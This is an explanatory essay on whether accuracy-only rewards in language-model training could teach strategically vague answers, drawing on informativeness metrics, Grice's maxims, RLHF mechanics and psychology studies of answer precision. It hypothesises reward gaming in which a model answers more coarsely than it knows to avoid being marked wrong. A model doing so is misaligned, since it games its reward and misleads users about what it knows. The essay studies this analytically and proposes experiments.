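# Do accuracy rewards make language models give vaguer answers?

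## What a vague answer is, and why a reward for accuracy might favour it

Most factual questions have several correct answers, which differ in how precise they are. For example, "14 March 1879", "1879", "the 1870s" and "the nineteenth century" are all correct answers to "When was Albert Einstein born?" Developers now train many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with rewards for correct answers. A model is less likely to be wrong about the century than about the day, so a reward based only on correctness might teach it to give the century even when it could have given the day.

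*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. This is close to the worry about vague answers, but an answer can be brief or uninformative in several ways, and the argument about precision concerns only one of them.

### Grain size and informativeness

The grain size of an answer is how specific it is. A date, for example, can be given to the day, the year, the decade or the century. The idea comes from psychology, where *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) described the precision of an uncertain judgment as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarse answer, which leaves many possibilities open, is what people ordinarily call vague.

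Informativeness is how much an answer narrows down the possibilities the listener started with. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, put numbers on it for dates. They imagine a listener who starts with a window of 1,000 years and thinks every day in it equally likely. An answer that shrinks the window to *w* years then scores

log(1000 / *w*) / log(1000 × 365),

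which gives 0 to an answer that leaves the whole millennium open and 1 to an answer that names the day.

| Answer | Window left open | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| the nineteenth century | 100 years | 0.180 |
| the 1870s | 10 years | 0.360 |
| 1879 | 1 year | 0.539 |
| 14 March 1879 | 1 day | 1.000 |

Each tenfold narrowing adds the same 0.18 to the score, so the year alone gets more than half of the maximum. These figures depend on what the imagined listener already knows. Someone who knows that Einstein was an adult in 1905 learns almost nothing from "the nineteenth century".

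The vagueness of many answers can't be measured in years. For example, "Michael Madhusudan Dutta" and "an Indian poet" are both correct answers to the question of who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, rank the correct answers from finest to coarsest and give the answer in place *i* an informativeness score of exp(−λ(*i* − 1)), where the analyst picks λ. With λ at 1, the finest answer scores 1, the next 0.37 and the third 0.14. They score accuracy separately, counting an answer as accurate if it matches any level on the list. So if "1879" and "the nineteenth century" are both correct, they get the same accuracy score and differ only in informativeness.

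How specific an answer should be depends on what the speaker knows. Yona and colleagues observe that we expect a parent to give a child's full date of birth, but only a year or a decade from someone talking about a half-familiar celebrity. An answer is over-specific when it gives more detail than the speaker's knowledge supports. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 for Mark Bils's date of birth in December 2023, its replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. The year was correct, but the varying days and months suggest that the model had learned only the year.

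Strategic vagueness is the opposite fault, in which a speaker answers more coarsely than their knowledge warrants because doing so brings an advantage. For example, a speaker might know the day an event happened but say "the 1870s" to be safe. Someone who knows only the decade would honestly give the same answer, so a reader cannot tell from a single answer whether the vagueness is strategic.

### What a coarse answer is not

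Hedging adds words of doubt without making the claim less specific, as in "probably 14 March 1879". Ellinger and Groh point out that a listener cannot tell from such a hedge whether the day, the month or the year is doubtful. The vaguer answer "1879" in effect indicates that the doubt is about the day and month, because it asserts only the year.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A speaker who is sure of the year but abstains because they are unsure of the day also withholds the year.

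A longer response can also leave claims out. A short life of Einstein might omit his place of birth while keeping its other claims just as specific. This matters for reading the evidence because researchers who study long responses tend to count claims. Claim precision is the share of the factual claims in a response that the evidence supports, and detail level is the number of supported claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the two as separate terms in a training reward. Neither measures how specific a claim is, so "Einstein was born in the nineteenth century" counts as one supported claim, just as his full date of birth would. A model could make every date in a biography vaguer without lowering its detail level, and its claim precision would stay the same or rise. Nor is a drop in the number of claims evidence that the remaining ones have become vaguer.

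Philosophers use "vague" in another sense, for terms that have borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, however carefully he is measured. A term can be broad without being vague in this sense, as "the nineteenth century" is, because its boundaries are sharp. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, draws the same distinction by contrasting "two or four or six", which expresses uncertainty about a number but has exact conditions for being true, with "many", which has no such conditions. Some phrases are both broad and vague, such as "around 1880", which is less specific than "1879" and also has fuzzy boundaries. Both entries also note the looser everyday sense, in which an answer is vague if it is too general or fails to settle the question. This is the sense in which an accuracy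 reward might make models vague.

### Truth against information in conversation

Human speakers also trade truth against information, and the philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of the norms involved. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats conversation as a cooperative activity governed by several maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purposes of the exchange require, and no more so, though Grice was unsure whether the second half was needed. Under the maxim of Quality, they should try to make their contribution true, and in particular should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

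The maxims can clash, and Grice's example is a coarse answer. A and B are planning a holiday in France, and both know that A would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that A needs more detail than this. A can explain the reply only by supposing that B lacks the evidence for a more exact answer, so A concludes that B does not know which town C lives in.

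That inference works only if B is cooperating. If B knows the town but prefers not to risk a mistake, the reply is still true, but it gives A a false belief about what B knows. Grice counts this as quietly violating a maxim, and notes that a speaker who does so is liable to mislead. B violates Quantity without the clash with Quality that would explain a vague answer from someone who didn't know the town. A reward that checks only whether an answer is true enforces part of Quality but not Quantity.

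### How developers train a model to answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" In supervised fine-tuning, developers correct this by collecting prompts with good responses, written by people or by other models, and continuing next-token training on them, usually counting only errors in predicting the response. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used around ten thousand examples, and the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used around a million. This procedure does not compare better answers with worse ones. If the example answers give full dates, the model will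 probably give full dates too, whether or not it knows them.

A preference reward is based on judgments, by people or by models, of which response is better. In the usual version, judges compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a numerical score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring the first response to the second is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. With human judges, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that training can optimise it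 too far. If the judges tend to prefer more or less precise answers, this training can pass that preference on to the model.

Training with a correctness reward still uses reinforcement learning, but replaces the learned score with a check. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) presents the simplest form alongside the preference version. In this form, the reward is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 if it does not. The grader, which decides whether an answer counts as correct, can be a matching rule, a program that runs tests on code, or another model that compares claims with evidence. The field calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model learns from differences in score between several attempts at the same question, so, as Lambert explains, it learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. The reward can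 therefore favour a vaguer answer such as "the 1870s" over "14 March 1879" only if the model sometimes produces each of them and the grader scores them differently.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for expecting vaguer models has five premises.

Premise 1: Models can choose their grain.

Premise 2: Coarser answers are more often true.

Premise 3: The reward pays for truth and not for information.

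Premise 4: Training finds what pays.

Premise 5: Nothing else in training pushes back.

Conclusion: A model trained with a correctness reward will come to answer more coarsely than its knowledge warrants.

In the first premise, a model can "choose" without any intention, as long as it can answer the same question with either a year or a full date and training can change how often it gives each. The relevant evidence comes from sampling a model many times on one question, and from attempts to instruct or fine-tune models to answer at a given level of detail.

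Coarser answers are more often true, mostly as a matter of logic. Anyone born on 14 March 1879 was born in 1879, so if the date is right, the year must be too. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the more specific a claim, the less likely it is to be true." This guarantee applies only when the coarse answer contains the fine one, so a model can still say "the 1860s" and be wrong. A model that is certain of the day, and right, also gains no accuracy by giving only the year. Researchers can grade the same answers at several levels of detail to measure how much accuracy real models could gain from being less specific.

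Whether the reward ignores how informative an answer is depends on the grader, and you can often tell by reading the grader's rules and calculating the expected reward for each kind of answer. Yona and colleagues use the example of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, which has its headquarters in the Barbican Centre in London. A matching rule marks "London" wrong if the answer key lists only the Barbican, but gives it full credit if the key also lists London. Both arrangements are called a "correctness reward", and much of the argument depends on which one developers use.

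To test the claim that training moves a model towards the answers that score best, an experiment should measure how specific a model's answers are, train it on a correctness reward that accepts coarse answers, and measure again. A change in specificity would not be enough to support the claim, because a model that used to invent exact dates and now gives years may only have stopped making up details. The experiment therefore also needs an independent estimate of how specific the model can be while still being correct. And if the model almost never gives answers like "the 1870s" before training, the reward will have very little to reinforce, even if such answers would score well.

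The broadest of the five premises is that nothing else that developers do to a model pushes it back towards specific answers. Fine-tuning examples may be full of exact dates, and some developers add an explicit bonus for detail. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which would slow a shift towards vaguer answers, though Lambert reports that many teams building reasoning models have dropped it. Preference rewards are probably the most important candidate, since developers often combine them with correctness rewards. The recipe for DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, ends with a stage that mixes the two. If raters dislike "the nineteenth century" as an answer to a question about a birth date, a preference reward will penalise it even where a correctness reward gives it full marks. Experiments on how listeners judge coarse answers are therefore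 relevant to this premise, as are studies of what raters and reward models prefer.

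## How people choose how precise to be

When people remember less about an event, they often describe it less precisely, which can keep their accuracy from falling. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) gives an example from eyewitness research. In 1996 the psychologist Fisher compared people's recall of a filmed robbery soon after watching it and 40 days later. They made the same number of statements both times, and about 90% were correct, but two independent judges found the later statements less precise. Only counting the statements and checking whether each was true, as researchers tend to do with long responses from language models, would have missed this change.

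Psychologists usually study how people choose their grain size by asking questions with numerical answers. The width of a range such as "1920 to 1930" is then a simple measure of how coarse the answer is.

### Ranges that miss half the time

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of 43 or 44 people. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. For each question, participants in this group saw several scales, divided for example into centuries, decades or single years, and marked one interval on whichever scale they felt comfortable using. The second group gave ranges they were 95% confident contained the answer. The third group gave a best guess and a margin of error, such as "1930, plus or minus 15 years".

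The ranges contained the right answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. The 55% includes answers on the coarsest scale, which covered every possibility and so could not be wrong. Without those answers, it drops to 46%.

The second group's result is the most surprising, since its members were supposed to be right 95% of the time. Yaniv and Foster calculated how much wider each person's ranges needed to be to reach that target. Even the best-calibrated person needed ranges five times as wide, and the median was 17 times as wide. If someone guessed that the United States has between 200 and 260 million people, a range 17 times as wide with the same midpoint would run from below zero to 740 million. Asking for 95% confidence seems to have had little effect, because this group's ranges were not significantly wider than those of the other two.

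Yaniv and Foster think that people use ranges to tell a listener roughly how large an error to expect, not to give limits that almost certainly contain the truth. The data fit this quite well. People who gave wider ranges made larger errors, with an average correlation between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the group, and the typical error was about as large as the range. The first group also chose coarser scales when they knew less, but only coarse enough to be right about half the time. Their hit rate stayed between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest. If they had put their best guesses on the finest scale every time, they would have been right only 5% of the time.

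Participants used the coarsest scale, the safest option, for only 16% of their answers and the next coarsest for 20%. Yaniv and Foster also cite 1993 experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter, who described a person and asked people to predict the person's category. People often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over the natural sciences as a whole, even though the broader category was bound to be safer. In one of these experiments, the broader category also had the higher expected payoff, which is fairly close to a reward for being right, but this did not make people vague.

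### Choosing between a fine and a coarse answer

Goldsmith and colleagues studied the choice more directly. In their first experiment, 40 students at the University of Haifa answered each of 40 questions with two ranges, one wider than the other. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, for example, they gave a two-year range and a ten-year range. They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which answer to submit.

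Students submitted the fine answer to 41% of the questions, though a student who cared only about being right would have submitted the coarse answer almost every time. The fine answers were right 32% of the time and the coarse answers 75%. The answers that students chose to submit were right 59% of the time, so they gave up some accuracy to be more informative. They were also fairly sensible about where to take the risk. The fine answers they submitted were right 50% of the time, compared with 21% for the fine answers they held back.

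People might choose how precise to be in at least two ways. They might give the most precise answer that they are confident enough in. Someone with a threshold of 80% might consider the exact year, then a five-year range, then a decade, and stop at the first answer that seems at least 80% likely to be right. Psychologists call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. People might instead maximise expected utility. For each possible answer, they combine the chance that it is right with how much it would be worth if right, and give the answer with the highest expected value.

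The two accounts differ over whether confidence in the coarse answer matters. A satisficer gives the fine answer if it is likely enough to be right, while a utility maximiser also considers how much more likely the coarse answer is to be right.

To tell the accounts apart, Goldsmith and colleagues paid students for their answers in a third experiment. The 32 students first answered every question at both widths and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then chose which answers to submit, with a table showing what each would pay. A correct coarse answer always earned 1 shekel, and a wrong answer of either kind cost 1 shekel. A correct fine answer earned 5 shekels on half of the questions and 2 shekels on the other half.

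Let *F* be the probability that the fine answer is right and *C* the probability that the coarse answer is right. If a correct fine answer pays 2 shekels and a wrong one loses 1, the expected value of giving the fine answer is 2*F* − (1 − *F*), or 3*F* − 1. The other expected values are calculated the same way.

| | Fine answer pays 5 | Fine answer pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the fine answer | 6*F* − 1 | 3*F* − 1 |
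| Expected value of the coarse answer | 2*C* − 1 | 2*C* − 1 |
| The fine answer is the better bet when | *F* > 0.33*C* | *F* > 0.67*C* |
| Share of fine answers that students submitted | 29% | 19% |

Suppose a student is 40% sure of a two-year range and 80% sure of a ten-year range. If a correct two-year range pays 5 shekels, submitting it earns 1.4 shekels on average and submitting the ten-year range earns 0.6, so the student should submit the two-year range. If a correct two-year range pays only 2 shekels, submitting it earns 0.2 on average, so the student should submit the ten-year range.

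By the same calculation, if a correct fine answer paid 1 shekel, the same as a correct coarse one, the fine answer would be the better bet only when *F* > *C*. That is impossible if the coarse range contains the fine one, so a student who wanted to maximise their winnings would never have a reason to prefer the fine answer.

Students submitted fine answers 29% of the time when precision paid more and 19% when it paid less. They also took more risks at the higher rate, where 45% of the fine answers they submitted were right, compared with 65% at the lower rate. Both accounts predict a change in this direction, so Goldsmith and colleagues tested which rule best reproduced each student's individual choices.

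The satisficing rule, with a threshold fitted to each student, reproduced about 90% of the choices. The average threshold was 74% confidence when fine answers paid 2 shekels and 58% when they paid 5. The utility rule, with a fitted threshold for the ratio of *F* to *C*, reproduced about 76%. This is no better than predicting the coarse answer every time, since students submitted it for 76% of the questions.

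A second test also went against the utility account. Suppose a student is 40% sure of the fine answer to each of two questions, but 50% sure of the coarse answer to the first and 90% sure of the coarse answer to the second. A utility maximiser would have more reason to give the coarse answer to the second question. But students were slightly more likely to give the fine answer when they were surer of the coarse one. Goldsmith and colleagues speculate that being sure of the coarse answer adds to a general feeling of confidence.

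I would not conclude that students ignored what answers were worth, because their thresholds moved with the payoffs.

But their adjustment was too small to earn them much. When Goldsmith and colleagues swapped the two payment schedules and recalculated the winnings, the average fell only from 14.6 shekels to 14.0. At the higher rate, always submitting the fine answer would have earned 17.9 shekels, and always submitting the coarse one would have earned 9.6. Students earned 20.0 by mixing the two, but they submitted far fewer fine answers than the payoffs justified. Under the utility rule, they should have given the fine answer once *F* reached a third of *C*, but they behaved as if it had to reach about two-thirds.

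Real questions rarely make people choose between two fixed interval widths, so Goldsmith and colleagues also asked five people to think aloud while answering ten of the questions however they liked. Asked how old John F. Kennedy was when he died, a person might start with "a bit over 40" and widen it to "between 40 and 45", or start with "young" and narrow it down. They seemed to be looking for the most precise answer they could still trust. Nobody gave Kennedy's age in months. Some people said "I don't know" even when they could surely have given a correct but very coarse answer, which the simple satisficing account does not explain.

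### When no answer is good enough

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, argue that people choose how precise to be using both a confidence threshold and a minimum standard of informativeness. Someone who has no idea when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* can still be fairly sure that it was between 1880 and 1970. According to the paper, people usually won't give an answer like this, even if it is the most precise one that passes their confidence threshold, because it is too uninformative.

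In this dual-criterion model, people look for the most precise answer that meets both a confidence threshold and an informativeness threshold. If they know enough about the topic, the second threshold makes no difference. But suppose someone wants to be at least 65% confident, thinks any range wider than 30 years would sound ridiculous, and needs a 90-year range to reach 65%. No answer meets both thresholds, so they have to violate one or decline to answer.

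Ackerman and Goldsmith expected people to sacrifice confidence for informativeness. Following Yaniv and Foster, they reason that a listener notices a useless answer immediately but may discover a wrong one much later, or never. A grader that checks only whether an answer is true reverses these incentives, because it penalises every error it detects but not useless answers.

How coarse an answer can be depends on the question and on who is asking. In a preliminary test, Israeli judges accepted "1920–1950" as a reasonably informative answer to when Franklin Roosevelt first became president. They rejected the equally wide range "1900–1930" for when David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, immigrated. Every Israeli high school student learns about Ben-Gurion, so people expect a more precise answer.

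In the main experiment, 24 students answered 20 moderately difficult questions and 20 very hard ones. In the first round, they could give a range of any width, and were told to be as helpful as possible to a friend, given the limits of their knowledge. They then answered the same questions at a fixed width, which the judges had picked as coarse but still reasonably informative. Another 24 students did the same experiment with the option of saying "don't know" in the first round.

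| | Hard questions | Moderate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the fixed width | 25% | 70% |
| Accuracy when students chose the width | 37% | 63% |
| Average confidence when students chose the width | 60% | 71% |
| "Don't know" responses, when available | 45% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 39% | 65% |
| Average confidence in the remaining answers | 69% | 79% |

The students could choose ranges of any width, but they didn't widen them enough to be right as often on hard questions as on moderate ones. They were right 37% of the time on the hard questions and 63% of the time on the moderate ones. They were also less confident in their answers to the hard questions, so they had noticed at least some of the extra risk.

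The simpler satisficing model could also explain the lower average confidence, since people might apply the same threshold to every question and exceed it by more on questions they know about. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore estimated each student's threshold, which averaged about 70%, and counted the answers with confidence below it. By one method, 45% of answers to the hard questions were below the threshold, compared with 27% for the moderate ones. A second method gave 56% and 35%. These estimates assume that each student has a single threshold for all questions. The results would also fit a threshold that drops when people know little, but people would still be accepting more risk of error to avoid a useless answer.

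The hard questions might have differed from the others in some way besides difficulty. To check this, Ackerman and Goldsmith ran another experiment with only hard questions and had students first read short texts containing the answers to half of them. Accuracy was 57% on the questions whose answers students had seen and 38% on the rest, so knowledge does seem to be what matters.

The "don't know" option lets people avoid the conflict, and students used it for more than a third of the questions. It roughly halved the share of answers below the estimated threshold, from 36% to 17% by the first method. In this setting, "don't know" can mean that a person knows something about the answer, but anything they could say with confidence would be too coarse to be worth saying.

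The option to abstain did not make the remaining answers much more accurate. Students who could abstain were 9 points more confident in their answers to hard questions than students who had to answer everything, but only 2 points more accurate. The comparison is rough because these were different groups, but it suggests that the students who could abstain were not very good at telling which answers to withhold.

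### Overconfidence or a wish to inform

Psychologists usually see narrow ranges as a sign of overconfidence, meaning that people think they know the answer more exactly than they do. Another explanation is that people know their ranges might be wrong but keep them narrow to be useful. The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern have developed this view into a general theory of guessing, in which a good guess balances the chance of being right against how many possibilities it rules out.

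Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, tested a version of the theory with boxes of coloured balls. People guessed which colour would come out in a random draw, and could name as many colours as they liked. In this version, the value of a guess is

*P* × *J*^*S*,

where *P* is the probability that the guess is right, *S* is the share of the colours that it leaves out, and *J* is how much the guesser values being specific. Take a box with five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one green. The values for naming the most common colours are as follows, for four illustrative values of *J*.

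| Colours named | Chance of being right | *J* = 1 | *J* = 2 | *J* = 5 | *J* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42% | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 2.34 |
| Two | 67% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.49 | 2.11 |
| Three | 92% | 0.92 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| Four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When *J* is 1, only accuracy counts, and the best guess is all four colours, which gives the listener no information. As *J* rises, the best guess becomes three colours, then two, then one.

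The theory predicts people's guesses fairly well overall, but not for this box. According to *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025), it predicts that most people will name two colours, but most named either one or three. "Red or blue" is an odd guess when there are as many yellow balls as blue ones. Quillien and colleagues think this is because a guess conveys the speaker's whole view of what is likely, and "red or blue" wrongly implies that blue is likelier than yellow. On their account, people choose the guess that would most accurately convey their beliefs to a listener.

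Dorst and Mandelkern also apply their theory to ranges. A narrower range rules out more possibilities, so asking people for a range encourages them to narrow it, whatever level of confidence the experimenter requests. Dorst and Mandelkern point out that when people give 90% ranges and then estimate how many are right, they say about six in ten. This suggests that people were never 90% confident in their ranges.

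One objection is that someone who understands a request for a 90% range but gives their usual range anyway has made a mistake, even though ranges that are right half the time may be best in daily life. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that few experiments give people a good reason to follow the instructions, and that it is hard to design a payment that would. Paying for every range that contains the answer encourages enormous ranges. Paying people to hit a 95% target overall doesn't work either, as Yaniv and Foster's students noticed, because people can answer "zero to one billion" to 95% of the questions and get the rest wrong on purpose.

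Quillien and colleagues offer an explanation of why people's ranges are right about half the time. They suppose that a listener takes the midpoint of a range as the speaker's best guess and assumes the speaker's uncertainty is proportional to the range's width. That is, σ = *kw*, where σ is the standard deviation of the speaker's beliefs and *w* is the width. They estimated *k* at 0.74 from an experiment in which 98 people judged which of two ranges was the better answer. To be understood correctly by such a listener, a speaker should give a range that extends *w*/2 = σ/(2 × 0.74), or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, on either side of their best guess. If the speaker's beliefs follow a normal distribution, a range of that size has about a 50% chance of containing the answer.

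The match with the observed hit rates is encouraging but loose. When Quillien and colleagues fitted their model to the surviving data from Yaniv and Foster's 1995 experiments, the best-fitting value of *k* was 1, which by the same arithmetic implies a hit rate of about 38%. The derivation also assumes that speakers judge their own uncertainty correctly, so it shows that people could give narrow ranges without being overconfident, but not that they aren't overconfident.

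There is good evidence that people overestimate how much they know, even when they aren't choosing how precise to be. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore asked people for single estimates and penalized guessing too high and guessing too low differently. If the penalty for guessing too low is larger, people should raise their estimates, and the less they know, the more they should raise them. People adjusted their estimates less than their actual knowledge warranted. A wish to give an informative range can't explain this, because nobody was giving a range.

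Goldsmith and colleagues found that when students were equally confident in a precise answer and a coarse one, the coarse one was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right. They seem to have underestimated how much safer a coarser answer is, which would lead them to give precise answers too often even if they were trying to be careful.

Both explanations are probably right, and Ackerman and Goldsmith's confidence ratings give a rough idea of how much each contributes. On the hard questions, students who could choose any width settled for answers they thought were 60% likely to be right. They could have widened their ranges to be safer, so they plausibly stopped there because they wanted to be informative. But only 37% of those answers were right, and that 23-point gap looks like overconfidence. On the moderate questions, the gap was only 8 points.

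## How listeners judge coarse answers

Speakers who narrow their ranges to be useful rely on listeners to forgive some error. In 1995, Yaniv and Foster tested this by giving people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They also gave the correct answer, 159, and asked which estimate was better. Ninety percent of respondents chose "140–150", even though only "50–300" included the correct answer.

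Choosing the narrow range is more reasonable than it sounds. Its midpoint is 14 countries too low, while the midpoint of the wide range, "50–300", is 16 too high. Anyone who took the midpoints as best guesses would therefore have done slightly better with the narrow range, even though it is wrong. The wide range is right only because it rules out so little. People will evidently accept a small error to avoid a useless answer, but they might not accept a large one.

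### Error against width

To explain choices like this, Yaniv and Foster proposed a formula for how much a listener dislikes an estimate. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give it as

*L* = |*t* − *m*| / *g* + *α* ln(*g*),

where *t* is the true value, *m* is the midpoint of the range, *g* is its width and *α* is the weight that the listener puts on informativeness. A lower *L* is better. The formula agreed with how participants ranked estimates in the three studies that Yaniv and Foster ran.

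The first term, the normalized error, is the size of the mistake relative to the precision the speaker claimed. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) give the example of John and Bill, who both arrive at a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to be there at "5:00" and Bill at "fivish". John seems later because he committed to a more exact time. Widening a range reduces the normalized error but increases the second term, so the listener has to trade one off against the other.

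| Estimate | Normalized error | ln(width) | *L* when *α* = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–150 | 14 / 10 = 1.4 | 2.30 | 3.10 |
| 50–300 | 16 / 250 = 0.064 | 5.52 | 4.15 |

The narrow range wins if *α* is greater than about 0.4. Yaniv and Foster estimated *α* at 0.74, which is unrelated to the 0.74 that Quillien and colleagues estimated for how listeners interpret width.

The formula also implies that the range a listener likes best will often miss the true value. If the midpoint is off by *e*, *L* is lowest when the width is *e*/*α*, or about 1.35*e*, but a range must be at least 2*e* wide to contain the true value. A speaker doesn't know *e* in advance, but could please this listener by making ranges 1.35 times as wide as their average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, those ranges will contain the true value about 41% of the time. That is not far below the hit rates in Yaniv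 and Foster's 1997 experiments, so speakers may be giving ranges of roughly the width listeners want.

One weakness of the formula is that it gives no separate credit for being right, so a range that just includes the truth scores almost the same as one that just misses it. Isengildina and Mattos tested this with 39 students, who imagined owning shares and chose between forecasts of the share price in six months. The forecasts differed in price, in width and in how close they came to the stock's final value. The formula explained only about 21% of the variation in what students would pay, and the best-fitting *α* was 1.46, about twice the original estimate. When Isengildina and Mattos counted correctness separately, students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final value, compared with a starting price of $30. In another version of the analysis, each extra dollar of width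 reduced what students would pay by $2.46.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, argues that when predictions give a single number, people care less and less about each additional unit of error, and care more about being right than about keeping their expected error small. If so, dividing the error by the width will exaggerate how much listeners dislike very large errors.

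Listeners may also be judging the speaker more than the answer. In another of Yaniv and Foster's studies, respondents imagined being a senator who had asked two aides how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. One aide said $20 to $40 billion and the other $18 to $20 billion. The actual figure was $22.5 billion. Respondents chose which aide they would rather consult in future. Yaniv and Foster report that their model predicted the choices across such pairs, though they don't say how many people chose each aide. With *α* at 0.74, the 1995 formula gives a slightly better score to the aide who was wrong. A senator could reasonably prefer that aide too, because someone who narrowly misses with a $2 billion range may know more about the budget than someone who is right with a $20 billion range.

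### Precision as a sign of knowledge

Listeners seem to draw this conclusion even when nobody has told them the right answer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on exact and round numbers by the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, volunteers judged how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions, and thought someone who answered "20.85 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the other, volunteers playing a game like *The Price Is Right* preferred advice from audience members who suggested prices such as $63 to advice from those who suggested prices such as $60.

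A round number often stands for a range, which makes it a coarse answer. Yaniv and Foster make the same point about "an hour", which could cover 55 or 64 minutes, while "60 minutes" sounds exact. These experiments therefore come fairly close to testing grain size, although the difference in coarseness between $60 and $63 is tiny compared with that between a century and a day.

Selling advice can encourage people to be more and more precise. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, found that overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and that competition made them more overconfident. A 2009 account, reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes an experiment of this kind. Over eight rounds, volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying,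 they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers attracted more buyers, and advisers' answers became more precise over the rounds. This trend disappeared when there was only one adviser and buyers could only choose whether to buy.

Trusting precise answers is a reasonable rule. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information about accuracy beyond people's stated confidence. The rule fails when speakers learn that listeners reward precision and start adding digits they can't support.

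### Ranges that listeners accept

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people did not rate advice lower when it gave a range instead of an exact prediction. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, who received advice about uncertain events and then rated it or chose between advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes an example about basketball: "The Bucks and the Cavaliers will score between 197 and 217 points."

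Participants did dislike some other expressions of doubt. They gave worse ratings to advisers who began with "I am not sure" or said that a team would "probably" win. But they rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" above a flat prediction of victory. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes a result from a choice between two advisers, one giving a flat prediction and the other an approximate chance. When the second adviser gave the chance, 82.4% of participants chose that adviser, compared with only 16.2% when the second adviser gave the flat prediction. This is strong evidence that people accept numerical hedging, but a percentage is not a coarser answer to the question of who will win.

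Gaertig and Simmons later ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants to test whether people are more likely to follow advice that includes a range (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*). Participants made their own predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. At least half also saw a range around that guess. Those who saw the range followed the advice slightly more in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the final study, participants guessed how 100 people had answered survey questions. They chose the adviser's guess over their own 35% of the time when it came alone and 41% of the time when it came with a range.

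These ranges were added to a best guess, so advice with a range contained more information than advice without one. The equivalent for Einstein's birth would be "1879, and almost certainly between 1875 and 1885", which is not vague. The range also let people check their own guesses. Most of the benefit came from participants whose first prediction fell outside it, perhaps because they could see that they were far off. Gaertig and Simmons limit their conclusion to intervals that are neither too wide nor too narrow to be informative.

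Their 2018 experiments are more relevant to coarse answers because a range could replace the exact prediction. But the range of 197 to 217 points extends only about 5% on either side of its midpoint, and nobody can know a basketball score in advance. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* relates this to a principle from the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten, that an estimate should be as precise as the uncertainty of the outcome allows, and says that a speaker who gives an exact prediction of something that can't be calculated will seem less credible. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that in a medical setting, too, people found risks with decimal places less believable than whole numbers.

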